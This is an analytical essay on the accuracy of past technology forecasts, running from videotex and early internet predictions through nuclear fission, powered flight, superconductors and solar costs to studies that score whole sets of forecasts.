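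Its researchers correctly predicted that people would work at home outside office hours, bank without visiting a branch, get music and video on demand, and read news only on topics they liked. They also warned that the same systems would "carry a stream of information out of the home" about the people who lived there. Pew Research Center's *32 years ago, experts foresaw much of today's digital world* lists these successes beside some failed predictions, including regular electronic referenda and the end of the two-party system, with networks of voters backing perhaps hundreds of slates. Videotex never caught on in the United States, mainly because it was slow and had no common standard.

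Whether the 40 percent forecast came true depends on what videotex means. Almost no households had it in 2000 if it means the television sets and special terminals that the researchers had in mind. If it means any two-way information service in the home, the forecast was almost exactly right, since the US Commerce Department found that 41.5 percent of households had internet access in August 2000. A manufacturer who built videotex terminals because of the report would have lost money, but a bank that used it to plan for customers who never visited a branch would have done well.

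Kelly also graded the report, giving it "KINDA" in The Technium's *The Binding Uncertainty of the Present*. His main objection is that "two-way" in 1982 meant traffic between a household and a big media company, which left out the development that mattered in the 1990s, ordinary people communicating with one another in huge numbers. This is fair as a description of the videotex business. It is less fair to the researchers, who did expect people to communicate with one another. They expected friendships and peer groups to form electronically, and voters to find one another and write their own lists of candidates.

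Companies in the videotex business were more optimistic than the institute. In the early 1980s, several of them forecast how many American households would have videotex by 1990. *The Market for New Residential Services* reports that their forecasts ranged from 4 million to 25 million. The actual number was about one million, so even the lowest forecast was four times too high. The investors of 1982 had made the opposite mistake from the one Kelly describes. They put money into the online household because they expected it too soon.

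Other forecasters focused on the personal computer. *Information Technologies in the Home*, from the mid-1980s, predicted that by 1988 more than half of the home computers sold would be able to exchange messages with other computers and reach outside information services. This was closer to what happened than the forecasts about television sets. But forecasters could foresee networked home computers and still draw the wrong conclusion. *Asking the wrong questions* describes a 1990 report from TeleGeography, a telecommunications research firm, which expected home computers to send data across borders over a network. The report inferred that the number of international telephone calls would rise and discussed how national telephone monopolies should charge one another for them, but the internet ended up carrying the calls.

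### Counting the predictions of the 1990s

Anyone who quotes Baran or the videotex investors is choosing a witness. One way around this is to collect every prediction that meets a fixed rule. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), did this for the telephone in 1983, with 186 predictions that spanned 65 years. He sorted them into four types:

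- people will use the telephone in a certain way
- people will use it in a certain way, and this will change society in a certain way
- wide use of the telephone will change society in a certain way
- anything else.

Pool found that the best predictions came from people who thought about the technology and the market at the same time.

Book and Frontani, in *Forecasting the Internet*, applied Pool's method to 244 predictions from 1993 to 1995, the years between the first easy-to-use web browser and the end of federal funding for the internet. They searched mainly *Wired* and *The New York Times*, along with other newspapers and magazines and *Being Digital*, a 1995 book by Nicholas Negroponte of MIT. For each prediction they recorded who made it, what it was about, and which of his types it belonged to. The mix of types was much the same as for the telephone, with somewhat more emphasis on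 uses. The subject matter differed more, as most of the telephone predictions were about economics, while the internet ones were more often about people exchanging ideas.

Book and Frontani did not try to score the predictions, because most were too vague. Their example is Negroponte's forecast that software agents would search the Web and assemble a personal newspaper for each user. Some people had done exactly that by 2002, but he had not said how many would. (It was also hardly a new idea, since a newspaper arranged to suit its reader was the second item on Baran's list.)

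A year later, a larger team at the same university started a broader collection. Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database* holds more than 4,200 statements made by about 1,000 people from 1990 to 1995. Janna Anderson and 65 undergraduates gathered them from books, speeches, broadcasts, research papers and online discussions as well as the press. Elon University's *Understanding Search Fields in the Early '90s Predictions Database* explains that they left out any statement without a clear date, which is a good rule for collecting contemporaneous forecasts. It also warns that reporters and editors had filtered most of what people said, sometimes by misquoting them.

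Collections like these are useful for refuting claims that nobody had thought of something. If a dated article from 1993 makes a claim about online banking, somebody had thought of it by then. The collections are much less useful for measuring recorded surprise. Hardly any of the statements came with a probability, so nobody can convert them into bits. The number of predictions on a theme also doesn't show how many people believed it, because editors print bold claims by famous people, and people who expect little to happen seldom say so.

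Book and Frontani also chose their search terms after they knew which network had won, so their collection will contain too few wrong predictions. They searched for "Internet" alongside words such as "predict" and "forecast". Although they added "information superhighway" and a few other terms, they could easily have missed an article predicting the triumph of interactive television.

Kelly himself is in the Elon University database, with an entry from a January 1994 *Guardian* article headlined "In 2004 We'll All Live on the Internet".

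### How fast it would grow

Most of the predictions that can be scored are about numbers. Negroponte guessed that a billion people would be connected by 2000. Vinton Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols, said in 1994 that there would be 300 million users by the end of the decade. Estimates run from just under 300 million at the end of 1999 to about 400 million a year later, so Cerf was very close, while Negroponte's guess was more than double even the higher estimate. Dave Chalk, whom Book and Frontani describe as an industry expert, expected online shops to take 5 percent of retail sales by the end of the decade. In the United States they took about 1 percent in 2000 and did not reach 5 percent until more than ten years later.

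The doubters, by contrast, underestimated the internet. A 1993 *Washington Post* editorial suggested that any transformation from the information superhighway was "many years, and perhaps decades, away". In a 1995 *Newsweek* essay, Clifford Stoll mocked the idea that people would buy books and newspapers over the internet, and asked why his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month. Book and Frontani count him among the journalists who were wrong, but Stoll, who also denied that his telephone would ever merge with his computer, was an astronomer who had been online for years. His remark about the mall was probably true when he wrote it, but he mistakenly took the state of the network in 1995 as a guide to what it would become. Another of his predictions, that no CD-ROM could replace a competent teacher, still looks sound.

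Robert Metcalfe was even better informed, as a co-inventor of Ethernet, the standard way of connecting computers in an office. In December 1995 he wrote in the trade magazine *InfoWorld* that the internet would collapse catastrophically in 1996. Unlike most of the enthusiasts, he had given his forecast a deadline. The forecast was wrong, and in 1997 he blended a copy of the column and ate it in front of a conference audience.

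Some of the people closest to the Web did not want it to become a mass medium. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented it at the physics laboratory CERN, worried that a browser with pictures would clog the network, and he disliked recreational use of a medium he considered serious. Marc Andreessen, the student who wrote the Mosaic browser, thought pictures were the way to reach the public. His company launched its own browser in October 1994, and it had 1.1 million users within ten months. Someone asking about the Web's future in 1993 might have heard a much more modest forecast from Berners-Lee than from Andreessen.

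### Who would supply the content

Kelly's best evidence that people missed something comes from his own magazine, *Wired*. For *We Are the Web*, he went back to the issues he had edited before the summer of 1995. They described a future of 5,000 always-on channels, virtual reality and some email, which he summed up as "basically, TV that worked". He concluded that everyone had failed to see how much of the online world its users would make.

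Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher on online learning, objected at once in a note that shared Kelly's title, *We Are the Web* (2005). He wrote that Kelly may not have seen it coming but many writers did, and that *Wired* had eventually purged their vision from its pages.

The predictions that Book and Frontani collected mostly support Downes. James Cappio, writing in *Wired* itself, looked forward to a network in which people "can provide information as easily as they consume it", and where anybody could make art and distribute it to anybody else. The forecaster Paul Saffo thought individuals with unusual points of view might become the superstars of cyberspace. Berners-Lee had designed the Web so that publishing would be as simple as reading. By the mid-1990s, then, people had forecast the open web and were already using it. But these forecasters were describing something that already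 existed on a small scale, which is much easier than what Baran attempted. Others had come close to the idea much earlier. Licklider and Taylor expected online communities in 1968, Nelson wanted anyone to be able to publish on his system of linked documents, and the 1982 report predicted that peer groups would form electronically.

Kelly wrote that *society* missed the internet, which could still be true even though a few people had described it in detail. A 1964 poll of experts by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, supports him. *Asking the wrong questions* reports that the panel forecast household robots and automatic doctors by 1990, but not the internet, general-purpose computing or mobile phones. The panel may have come a little closer than that, because a 1964 forecast of a central data store "with wide access", which Muehlhauser found impossible to resolve, seems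 to come from the same poll. Even so, Licklider's network had made little impression on the panel four years after his paper. In 2025, The History of the Web's *We Are Still the Web* recalled that critics of the Web far outnumbered its believers in 1995, though this is an impression with no count to support it.

The reply is strong for the 1960s and the open web but weak for online services in general. By 1982 a federal agency had commissioned a study of the online household, *The New York Times* had reported the study's estimate, and companies were forecasting millions of customers. Most technologies are about as widely expected as that at best. Nobody seems to have surveyed the public in 1985 about whether they expected to go online, so we can only guess how far the expectation spread beyond business and government.

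### What experts expected of 2020

Forecasts about the internet's effects on people are harder to check, but one project has tried. Pew Research Center and Elon University asked groups of experts, in four rounds between 2005 and 2011, what digital life would be like in 2020. When the year came, Vogels, Rainie and Anderson (2020), in *Predicting the Internet*, returned to eight of the topics and interviewed some of the people who had answered. They give percentages for seven:

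| Scenario for 2020 | When asked | Experts' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone anywhere can get mobile access to a worldwide network at very low cost | 2005–06 | 56% agreed |
| Few lines divide professional from personal time, "and that's OK" | 2007–08 | 56% agreed |
| People are more tolerant, largely because of the internet | 2007–08 | 56% disagreed |
| The internet has enhanced human intelligence | 2009–10 | 81% agreed |
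| The internet has made institutions much more efficient and responsive | 2005–06 or 2009–10 | 72% agreed |
| Technology firms protect their users from government interference | 2011 | 51% agreed |
| English is so indispensable online that it has displaced some languages | 2011 | 57% disagreed |

(Vogels and colleagues date the question about institutions to 2005–06 in one place but to 2009–10 in their list of topics.) The eighth topic was virtual and augmented reality, which spread more slowly than some of the experts had expected.

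These percentages are the shares of experts who agreed with each ready-made scenario, not estimates of how likely it was. If every expert had believed the internet had a 55 percent chance of enhancing intelligence, all of them should have picked that scenario, giving a result of 100 percent. The actual 81 percent could have come from a group that was nearly certain or only leaning slightly that way. The experts also chose whether to take part, so they do not represent experts in general. Some scenarios combined several claims. To agree about intelligence, an expert had to accept that people would become smarter and make better choices, and that the writer Nicholas Carr was wrong to suggest that Google makes us stupid.

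Carr had expected harm and thinks later research has supported him. In 2020 he called it "stunning" how quickly smartphones and social media had changed people's behaviour. Downes was surprised at how slowly organisations had changed, and thought they would need another ten years. Both may be right, since a person can start using a smartphone much faster than a government can reorganise.

Jamais Cascio, a futurist who had argued against Carr, said that he had "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion. He and his colleagues had treated it as a technology for finding information, when its main use turned out to be interaction, and he thought most other people had overlooked emotion too. There is some support for this in earlier forecasts, which usually imagined the political effects as better information and more participation. The hundreds of voter slates in the 1982 report are one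 example. Another is a popular scenario described in *CATV Technology for Citizen Feedback*, a Canadian government paper, in which citizens with home terminals revive the New England town meeting and vote in instant referenda.

But some people made gloomier forecasts well before 2010. In the 1990s Saffo said that the Web would deliver community "with vengeance" and that people might find they did not want it. Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, warned in *Wired* of networks that fostered addiction to "electronic narcotics" built on instant gratification. A small majority of the experts asked in 2007–08 doubted that the internet would make people more tolerant.

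One of those doubters, the digital strategist Christine Boese, wrote at the time that the internet was strengthening the extremes and shrinking the middle, and that bigots found their views reinforced online. In 2020 she said that the years since had "GREATLY" surprised her. She had expected the polarisation but thought it needed the isolation of online life to grow, and she did not foresee people living in separate realities offline as well. Her forecast was right about the direction but underestimated the extent, so what happened differed less from her forecast than the interview alone suggests. She also recalled having been "very confident" in 2008, but this cannot be checked because the canvassing did not ask for a probability.

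## Which technologies did surprise the people closest to them?

Documents from the time show that nuclear fission, high-temperature superconductors and cheap solar power surprised specialists. The evidence that powered flight surprised the Wright brothers is weaker because it comes from something Wilbur Wright said seven years later.

### Clarke's list of the unexpected

Arthur C. Clarke's table of expected and unexpected inventions seems to list technologies that surprised the people closest to them. Arsov (2025), in *Quotes*, reproduces the table from the 1999 edition of *Profiles of the Future*, with sixteen lines in each column. The unexpected inventions and discoveries include X-rays, nuclear energy, radio and television, transistors, lasers and superconductors. The expected ones include cars, flying machines, submarines and telephones, as well as immortality, levitation and telepathy.

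Just before the table, Clarke describes the test that Kelly attributed to him in The Technium, which is whether a great mind of the past would understand an invention. But he gives a different rule for the table itself, which he meant to sort by foresight and sorted from memory. The expected column lists ideas that people had had for hundreds or thousands of years, and the unexpected column lists things that "to the best of my knowledge" nobody foresaw very much in advance.

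Clarke's memory was wrong about television, since *Punch* published a drawing in 1878 of a couple watching a distant game on a screen, decades before anyone built a television. His table also can't show what share of inventions came as a surprise, because everything in the unexpected column exists, while the expected column mixes working machines with fantasies. In the same book, Clarke complained about the "remarkably selective memories" of scientists who say that something is impossible and later claim to have said all along that it could be done.

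Clarke's own dates are better evidence than his table. In a novel he wrote in 1947, the first rocket hits the Moon in 1959, people orbit the Earth in 1970, and they land on the Moon in 1978. The first date was exactly right, but the other two events happened in 1961 and 1969. He recalled that most people had thought these dates wildly optimistic. They suggest that even a leading promoter of space travel expected it to take longer than it did, though dates in a novel are not quite forecasts.

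### Forty years of talk about atomic energy

Nuclear energy was only partly unexpected, although Clarke put it in his unexpected column. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) collected many statements scientists made about it in the four decades before 1939. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might only need a detonator. The next year Ernest Rutherford, who had studied radioactivity with him, wrote that anyone who could control the rate of radioactive decay would get an enormous amount of energy from a little matter.

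In H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), scientists discover artificial radioactivity in 1933, about a year before they really did, and atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities in a war in 1956. Rutherford told the US National Academy of Sciences in 1914 that the prospect of controlling radioactive decay did not seem "at all promising".

Other scientists disagreed about the date or refused to give one. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that people would certainly harness atomic energy, perhaps soon or perhaps in a century. J. B. S. Haldane, a British biochemist, thought in 1924 that it would come after travel to the Moon. The first reactor ran in 1942, 27 years before the Moon landing. Robert Millikan, who led the California Institute of Technology, believed that the creator had made the world foolproof against the dangers of atomic energy.

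The form atomic energy took was harder to foresee. Clarke pointed out that people who believed in atomic energy almost certainly pictured complicated electrical machines. They did not imagine that bringing two lumps of metal together would be enough.

Rutherford was talking about such a machine when he made his famous remark on 11 September 1933, at a meeting of the British Association in Leicester. In his Cambridge laboratory, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had fired protons at lithium and split it. According to figures Rutherford gave later, each successful hit released 17 million electron volts, about 17 times the energy of a million-volt proton. But only one proton in a hundred million made such a hit, so the machine used roughly six million times as much energy as it released. Backreaction (2011) compares the scheme to fuelling an engine with antimatter made at the physics laboratory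 CERN.

Rutherford was right about that method, but sources differ on whether he also ruled out every other one. In the version that Badash and colleagues quote, he says that people who think atomic energy is usable "with our present knowledge" are talking "moonshine". The next day's report in *The Times*, reproduced by Today in Science History, has no such condition. The notes to Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, quote a 1939 biography in which Rutherford goes further and doubts that anyone will ever control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value. The first version is accurate about the physics of 1933, but the last is a forecast that failed in the 1950s, when nuclear power stations began to supply electricity.

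He took the energy itself seriously. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* defends him by noting his fear that somebody might release it before people had learned to live in peace.

His colleagues were divided. When the Associated Press asked American scientists about the speech, three agreed with him, but Ernest Lawrence, who built particle accelerators at Berkeley, said that getting energy out was "purely a matter of marksmanship". In January 1936 Rutherford said that neutrons, which one of his colleagues had discovered in 1932, opened new possibilities if someone could produce slow ones using little energy. The same month Niels Bohr told the Royal Danish Academy that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more distant the goal seemed.

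### The discovery of fission

The physicist Leo Szilard read about Rutherford's speech in a London newspaper. As he remembered it, he was crossing a street when he thought of a way around the problem. If an atom that absorbed one neutron gave off two, those two could split two more atoms and release four. Ten rounds of doubling would turn one neutron into about a thousand, and eighty rounds into about 10²⁴. Such a chain reaction would supply its own projectiles, so nobody would have to use energy to accelerate them.

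The story of the street crossing is a recollection from about 1960, but patent records confirm that he had the idea early. He filed his first application in March 1934 and gave the key patent to the British Admiralty, which kept it secret until 1949.

Szilard still needed an element that would behave this way. He suspected beryllium, partly because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong, and later spent two weeks on indium, but neither worked. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

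That same month, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element a little over half as heavy. The uranium had split in two. Szilard heard about it in January and cabled the Admiralty on the 26th to cancel his letter. The letter and the cable are probably the best evidence of an expert's surprise in the history of nuclear energy. Szilard had looked for a chain reaction for years and had more reason than anyone to expect one, yet he gave up in the same month that Hahn and Strassmann found the reaction he needed.

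Hahn and Strassmann were astonished too. In their paper, they called the result "a drastic step which goes against all previous experience in nuclear physics" and allowed that a series of coincidences might have misled them. Between 1935 and 1938, researchers had tried to identify as many as sixteen radioactive products of uranium and had attributed most of them to new elements heavier than uranium. Badash and colleagues point out that known atomic masses already implied that splitting a heavy nucleus would release energy, yet they found no speculation about doing so. At least one scientist, the German chemist Ida Noddack, did suggest in 1934 that uranium might be breaking into large pieces, but nobody followed it up.

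Nuclear physicists did not expect an atomic bomb as soon as 1945, when the United States first used one. During 1939 it was common knowledge that fission might lead to a bomb, but according to Badash and colleagues, physicists thought this so distant that if anyone built one, it would be the next generation.

### Who recorded what Wright and Fermi said

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky uses remarks by Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi to argue that even the people about to make a breakthrough may think it is decades away. Both come from later recollections:

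| Remark | When he made it | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Wright: nobody will fly for fifty years | 1901 | Wright's own speech, November 1908 |
| Rutherford: atomic power is "moonshine" | 11 September 1933 | Newspapers the next day |
| Fermi: 10 percent | Early 1939 | Szilard's tapes from about 1960, printed in 1968 |
| Fermi: net power is fifty years away | About 1940 | Yudkowsky's memory; he says he did not keep the citation |

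Wright told his story in Paris while accepting a gold medal from the Aéro-Club de France. Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions* dates the speech to 5 November 1908, though Simanaitis (2014) dates the award to the 8th. Wright was famous by then and told the story to make fun of himself, which gave him a good reason to pick a striking number. He added that he had avoided all predictions ever since.

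Wilbur Wright probably was discouraged in 1901. In later testimony he recalled predicting that people would fly one day, but not in the brothers' lifetime. He was 34 in 1901, so this roughly agrees with the fifty years he gave in his earlier recollection. But both accounts are his own recollections, and what he did at the time suggests that the mood soon passed. On 18 September 1901, a few weeks after that summer's disappointing glider tests, he lectured to engineers in Chicago about the experiments. That autumn he and Orville built a wind tunnel, and a year later they had a glider they could steer. By then he would hardly have predicted that powered flight was fifty years away.

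The evidence of surprise is clearer for people further from the work. Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* quotes a *New York Times* editorial from 1903, the year the Wrights flew, which predicted that mathematicians and mechanics would need between one million and ten million years to build a machine that would really fly. The astronomer Simon Newcomb published what he considered a proof that no known materials and forces could carry a person far through the air. After the Wrights succeeded, he said that an aeroplane could never lift both a pilot and a passenger.

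The Fermi story is less direct. Szilard recalled that the Columbia University physicist Isidor Rabi had told Fermi about the idea of a chain reaction, and that Fermi had answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask why, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that uranium gave off neutrons when it split, which would allow a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said 10 percent. Szilard told this story to illustrate how he and Fermi had differed over what it meant to be cautious. He told it more than twenty years later, after Fermi's death, so the general disagreement is easier to trust than the exact words.

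If Fermi did say 10 percent, it is not clear whether he meant the chance that uranium gave off neutrons or the chance that a chain reaction would work. If he meant the neutrons, their discovery carried about 3.3 bits of surprise. He held the opinion only briefly. By Szilard's own account, Fermi had thought of the chain reaction independently, had already discussed it at a meeting in Washington, and was setting up an experiment to look for the neutrons. Szilard and Walter Zinn found them in one afternoon, on 3 March 1939.

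Doubts persisted at Columbia that month. On 16 March George Pegram, the head of the physics department, wrote to the US Navy that uranium might make an extraordinarily powerful explosive. He thought the probabilities were against it but did not want to disregard the possibility. His letter cannot confirm Fermi's number, but it makes it more plausible that he was sceptical a few weeks earlier.

The story has changed again in recent arguments about AI. In *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, Rabi replies that 10 percent is not remote if it means that they may die of it, and Fermi reconsiders. Szilard remembered Rabi's reply but did not remember Fermi reconsidering. In his version, the conversation began a lasting disagreement.

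### What the remarks can prove

Yudkowsky argues that experts who cannot see how to do something feel much the same whether it is fifty years away or two, so their confidence is a poor guide to the date. He does not claim that a technology always arrives soon after an expert calls it distant. Two anecdotes about men who called something distant and then did it are weak evidence for his argument. A proper test would also need the experts who said "fifty years" and were right, and people have little reason to repeat those stories.

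His essay is also wrong that Rutherford dismissed net energy from fission in 1933, because fission was not discovered until 1938. But Rutherford's record supports the argument better than either anecdote. He was about equally discouraging in 1914 and 1933, although the first reactor was 28 years away in 1914 and nine years away in 1933. Nobody could have told from those two statements alone that the first reactor was getting closer.

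But after the discovery of fission, experts quickly began to change their minds. Within three months, physicists in New York and Paris had found the extra neutrons, and Szilard was urging his colleagues to keep such work secret. In her reply to Yudkowsky, Grace (2021) argues that people usually respond to danger as evidence accumulates and discussion grows, without any single alarm. That describes nuclear physicists in 1939 fairly well, but Yudkowsky's account better fits the years before, when even Szilard gave up.

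Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, considered a wider range of cases and found that experts usually disagreed about which methods would work until someone succeeded. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to work, and some Manhattan Project scientists expected their bomb to fail completely. Korzekwa did not count cases systematically, and he thought there was about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the four patterns he described was mostly wrong. Disagreement about methods is also not enough to support Yudkowsky's claim, since researchers can disagree about which design will work while all expecting someone to succeed soon.

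### A limit that theory had not set

Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are cold. In 1957 physicists explained that this happens in metals because vibrations in the crystal bind electrons into pairs. By 1973 the highest temperature recorded for a superconductor was 23 kelvin (23 degrees above absolute zero), and published estimates put the limit for the known families of metals at roughly 30 to 40 kelvin. Many physicists came to treat this as a limit for all superconductors.

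In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory in Zurich, reported that a copper oxide began to superconduct at around 30 kelvin. Their paper's title began with the cautious word "Possible". Early the next year, other researchers reached 93 kelvin with a related material. This mattered in practice because liquid nitrogen, a cheap coolant, boils at 77 kelvin. The record had risen by only a few degrees in the two decades before 1986, then quadrupled in about a year.

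Accepted theory had not ruled out high-temperature superconductivity, though people often say it had. In 1964 William Little proposed that certain organic molecules might superconduct even at room temperature, through a different pairing mechanism. In 1968 Neil Ashcroft used the accepted theory to predict that metallic hydrogen would superconduct at high temperatures. In 2015 experimenters found that hydrogen sulphide under very high pressure superconducts at 203 kelvin, apparently through the same crystal vibrations that cause superconductivity in ordinary metals. Physicists had based their expected temperature limit on the materials they had tried, much as Rutherford had based his pessimism on the machines he had.

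In 1985 hardly anybody was considering copper oxides as superconductors, and in 1937 hardly anybody was considering that a uranium nucleus could split, so most experts had nothing specific to forecast. By contrast, anyone could picture video calling in 1878, so people could argue about its price and when it would arrive.

### Secrets and steady trends

Experts can also understand the physics and still misjudge what other people are doing. In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run America's wartime science, told a Senate committee that a 3,000-mile rocket carrying an atomic bomb to a chosen city was "impossible for many years". As Clarke reconstructs the arithmetic, the five-ton bomb needed a rocket weighing about 200 tons, while Germany's V-2, the largest rocket of the war, weighed fourteen. The United States largely dropped work on long-range rockets for several years. The Soviet Union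 made the same calculation and built the 200-ton rocket. Bush was wrong about how much the Soviet government was willing to spend, which it had no reason to disclose.

But keeping a project secret doesn't always hide the idea behind it. In a House of Lords debate in May 1945, two months before the first test, several peers spoke casually of an "atomic bomb". Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, knew all about the project and told them not to believe everything they heard. The public was surprised that August to learn that the bomb existed, but at least some people outside the project had been talking about such a weapon.

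Specialists badly underestimated how fast the cost of solar power would fall, even though the technology was not secret, relied on no new physical effect, and had public prices. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Rupert Way and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020, all from the large models that researchers use to plan climate policy. The average projected decline was 2.6 percent a year, and every projection was below 6 percent. Costs actually fell by about 15 percent a year. A system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost about $77 in 2020 at the average projected rate and $54 at 6 percent, but it actually cost about $20.

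A simple trend would have done better. One kind of trend model assumes that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year. Another assumes that they fall by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles:

cost = C₀ × (x / x₀)^(−b)

Here x is the total produced so far, C₀ is the cost when that total was x₀, and b sets how quickly costs fall. If each doubling of x cuts costs by 20 percent, roughly the historical rate for solar panels, ten doublings reduce them to about a tenth of their original level.

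In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (2021), Jing Meng and colleagues used surveys in which specialists had given ranges for the future costs of energy technologies. They compared these ranges with what trend models would have forecast from the data available at the time, then checked both against actual 2019 costs for six technologies. Overall, the models came much closer to the actual costs than the experts did and allowed for more uncertainty.

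Perhaps the specialists knew too much about the obstacles. Someone who works on solar cells can list good reasons for costs to stop falling, such as expensive silicon or the limits of a particular design. Improvements nobody has made yet are harder to list, but a trend includes the effect of similar improvements in the past. Trends can still mislead, and even the models in Meng and colleagues' study underestimated progress in almost every technology.

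## How accurate were past technology forecasts when whole collections are scored?

Several researchers have scored whole collections of technology forecasts, and the share that came true ranges from under a tenth to almost nine-tenths. The share depends heavily on which forecasts they chose, how they interpreted vague wording, and how far from its predicted date an event could happen and still count.

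In an early study, *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) found that fewer than half of the predictions Americans made in those years had come true or were in the process of coming true. General technical expertise helped only slightly, if at all, and expertise in the field being predicted made no difference. Predictions that things would stay the same did about as well as predictions of change. By including predictions still in process, Wise gave credit to some that were only partly right decades after they were made.

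### One list, several scores

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. It is probably the most closely studied list of technology forecasts. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts from industry and universities to judge the list.

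*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how judges scored 100 forecasts. Each judge rated every forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), with 2 for a good prediction that had come true and 3 for "Not Yet". A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. This was fairly strict, since a forecast failed if seven judges gave it a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3. About 45 of the 100 passed. The highest-rated forecasts included business use of computers and satellite broadcasts directly to homes. The lowest-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

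The judges differed a good deal in how many forecasts they accepted. They tended to agree on plainly worded ones, such as the satellite broadcasts, and to disagree on ones like "new techniques for keeping physically fit". Hines, who teaches forecasting at the University of Houston, went through the same list alone and judged that 49 had clearly happened and another 25 were close. By his count, Kahn and Wiener were right about half the time, or about three-quarters if the close ones are included.

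Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that responsible people could be found to argue for each innovation, and that they themselves would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive by 2000. He admits that the wording is ambiguous, and in the book Kahn and Wiener deny trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. But they also list 25 "less likely" innovations separately, with odds that work out to between 17 and 83 percent, so the odds for the main list should have been above that.

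If Kahn and Wiener gave each innovation a 90 percent chance, the 45 successes carried about 0.15 bits of surprise each and the 55 failures about 3.3 bits each, for a total of roughly 190 bits. Giving every innovation a 50 percent chance would have been better, with a total of 100 bits.

### Forecasts that had to come true on time

Other studies required an event to happen near its predicted date. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether a forecast's method and eight other attributes affected its accuracy. They scored about 300 forecasts for the US Department of Defense, and counted one as a success if it met this condition:

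|actual year − predicted year| ≤ 0.3 × (predicted year − year of the forecast)

To count as a success, a forecast made in 1990 about 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that about 38 or 39 percent of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of longer ones did.

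In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Mullins, one of the same researchers, applied the method to forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. The forecasts came from 16 documents chosen by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that paid for the work, including *The Year 2000*, United Nations population projections and RAND's 1964 poll of experts. Her team extracted 769 forecasts and checked 435 of them, usually against at least two sources. They left out more than 300 because they lacked time or good enough information. Mullins then removed 12 forecasts that had missed their dates by more than 23 years. Of the remaining 423, 152 (36 percent) had succeeded. The rate for technology forecasts alone was 37 percent.

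This time, looking further ahead made no clear difference. The success rate was 34 percent for ten-year forecasts, 34 percent for those of 11 to 20 years and 37 percent for longer ones. These results are hard to reconcile with the 14 percent in the earlier study. The rule also allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast but nine years on a thirty-year one, so similar success rates don't mean that people can date an event thirty years away as precisely as one ten years away.

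Mullins also concluded that every forecasting method beat an uninformed guess, which she estimated would succeed 21 percent of the time. Her figures don't support this for expert opinion, which succeeded only 17 percent of the time. Her test could show that a method was worse than guessing, but failing to show that is not evidence that the method was better. Nearly all the expert forecasts also came from the RAND poll, so they are weak evidence about experts in general. Among the methods with a reasonable number of cases, extending a measured trend did best, at 49 percent. In an earlier report for the Pentagon, Mullins had also found that trends gave better dates than opinions did, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

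The date rule also counts an invention that arrives too early as a failure, which can produce odd results. RAND's experts predicted in 1964 that the military would be using a lightweight personal rocket weapon by 1984, but the bazooka had existed since 1942. Mullins's researchers assumed they were probably misreading the forecast.

Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* raises the related objection that the study treats every forecast as a prediction of when something will first happen. For example, a 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion. Most readers would judge that forecast by how close the number was to the true population, but Mullins's method uses the year in which the population reached 6.35 billion. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, advised against drawing major conclusions from it.

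### What counts as having arrived

The highest success rates come from military forecasts. Kott and Perconti, both of the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 statements from the 1990s about the technology of ground warfare in 2020, leaving out any that were too vague to judge. The statements came from a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book, an Army project and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists assessed the statements in their own fields, so each statement had between four and ten judges.

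*How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) reports an average score of 76 percent. If a statement only had to be at least half true, 81 percent passed, and 89 percent passed if it only had to point to a promising line of research that people were still pursuing. The paper summarises the accuracy as "76% or better", depending on the definition used.

These figures are high partly because the standard for a correct forecast was easy to meet. A device counted if it had passed its final tests, was on sale, or was in use anywhere in the world, "even if experimental", whether or not armies bought it in any numbers. Kott and Perconti chose this standard because whether an army buys a weapon depends on wars and budgets as well as on technology. That makes sense for planning research, but the same standard would count a forecast that AT&T's Picturephone would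 arrive by 1970 as correct, even though the product failed commercially.

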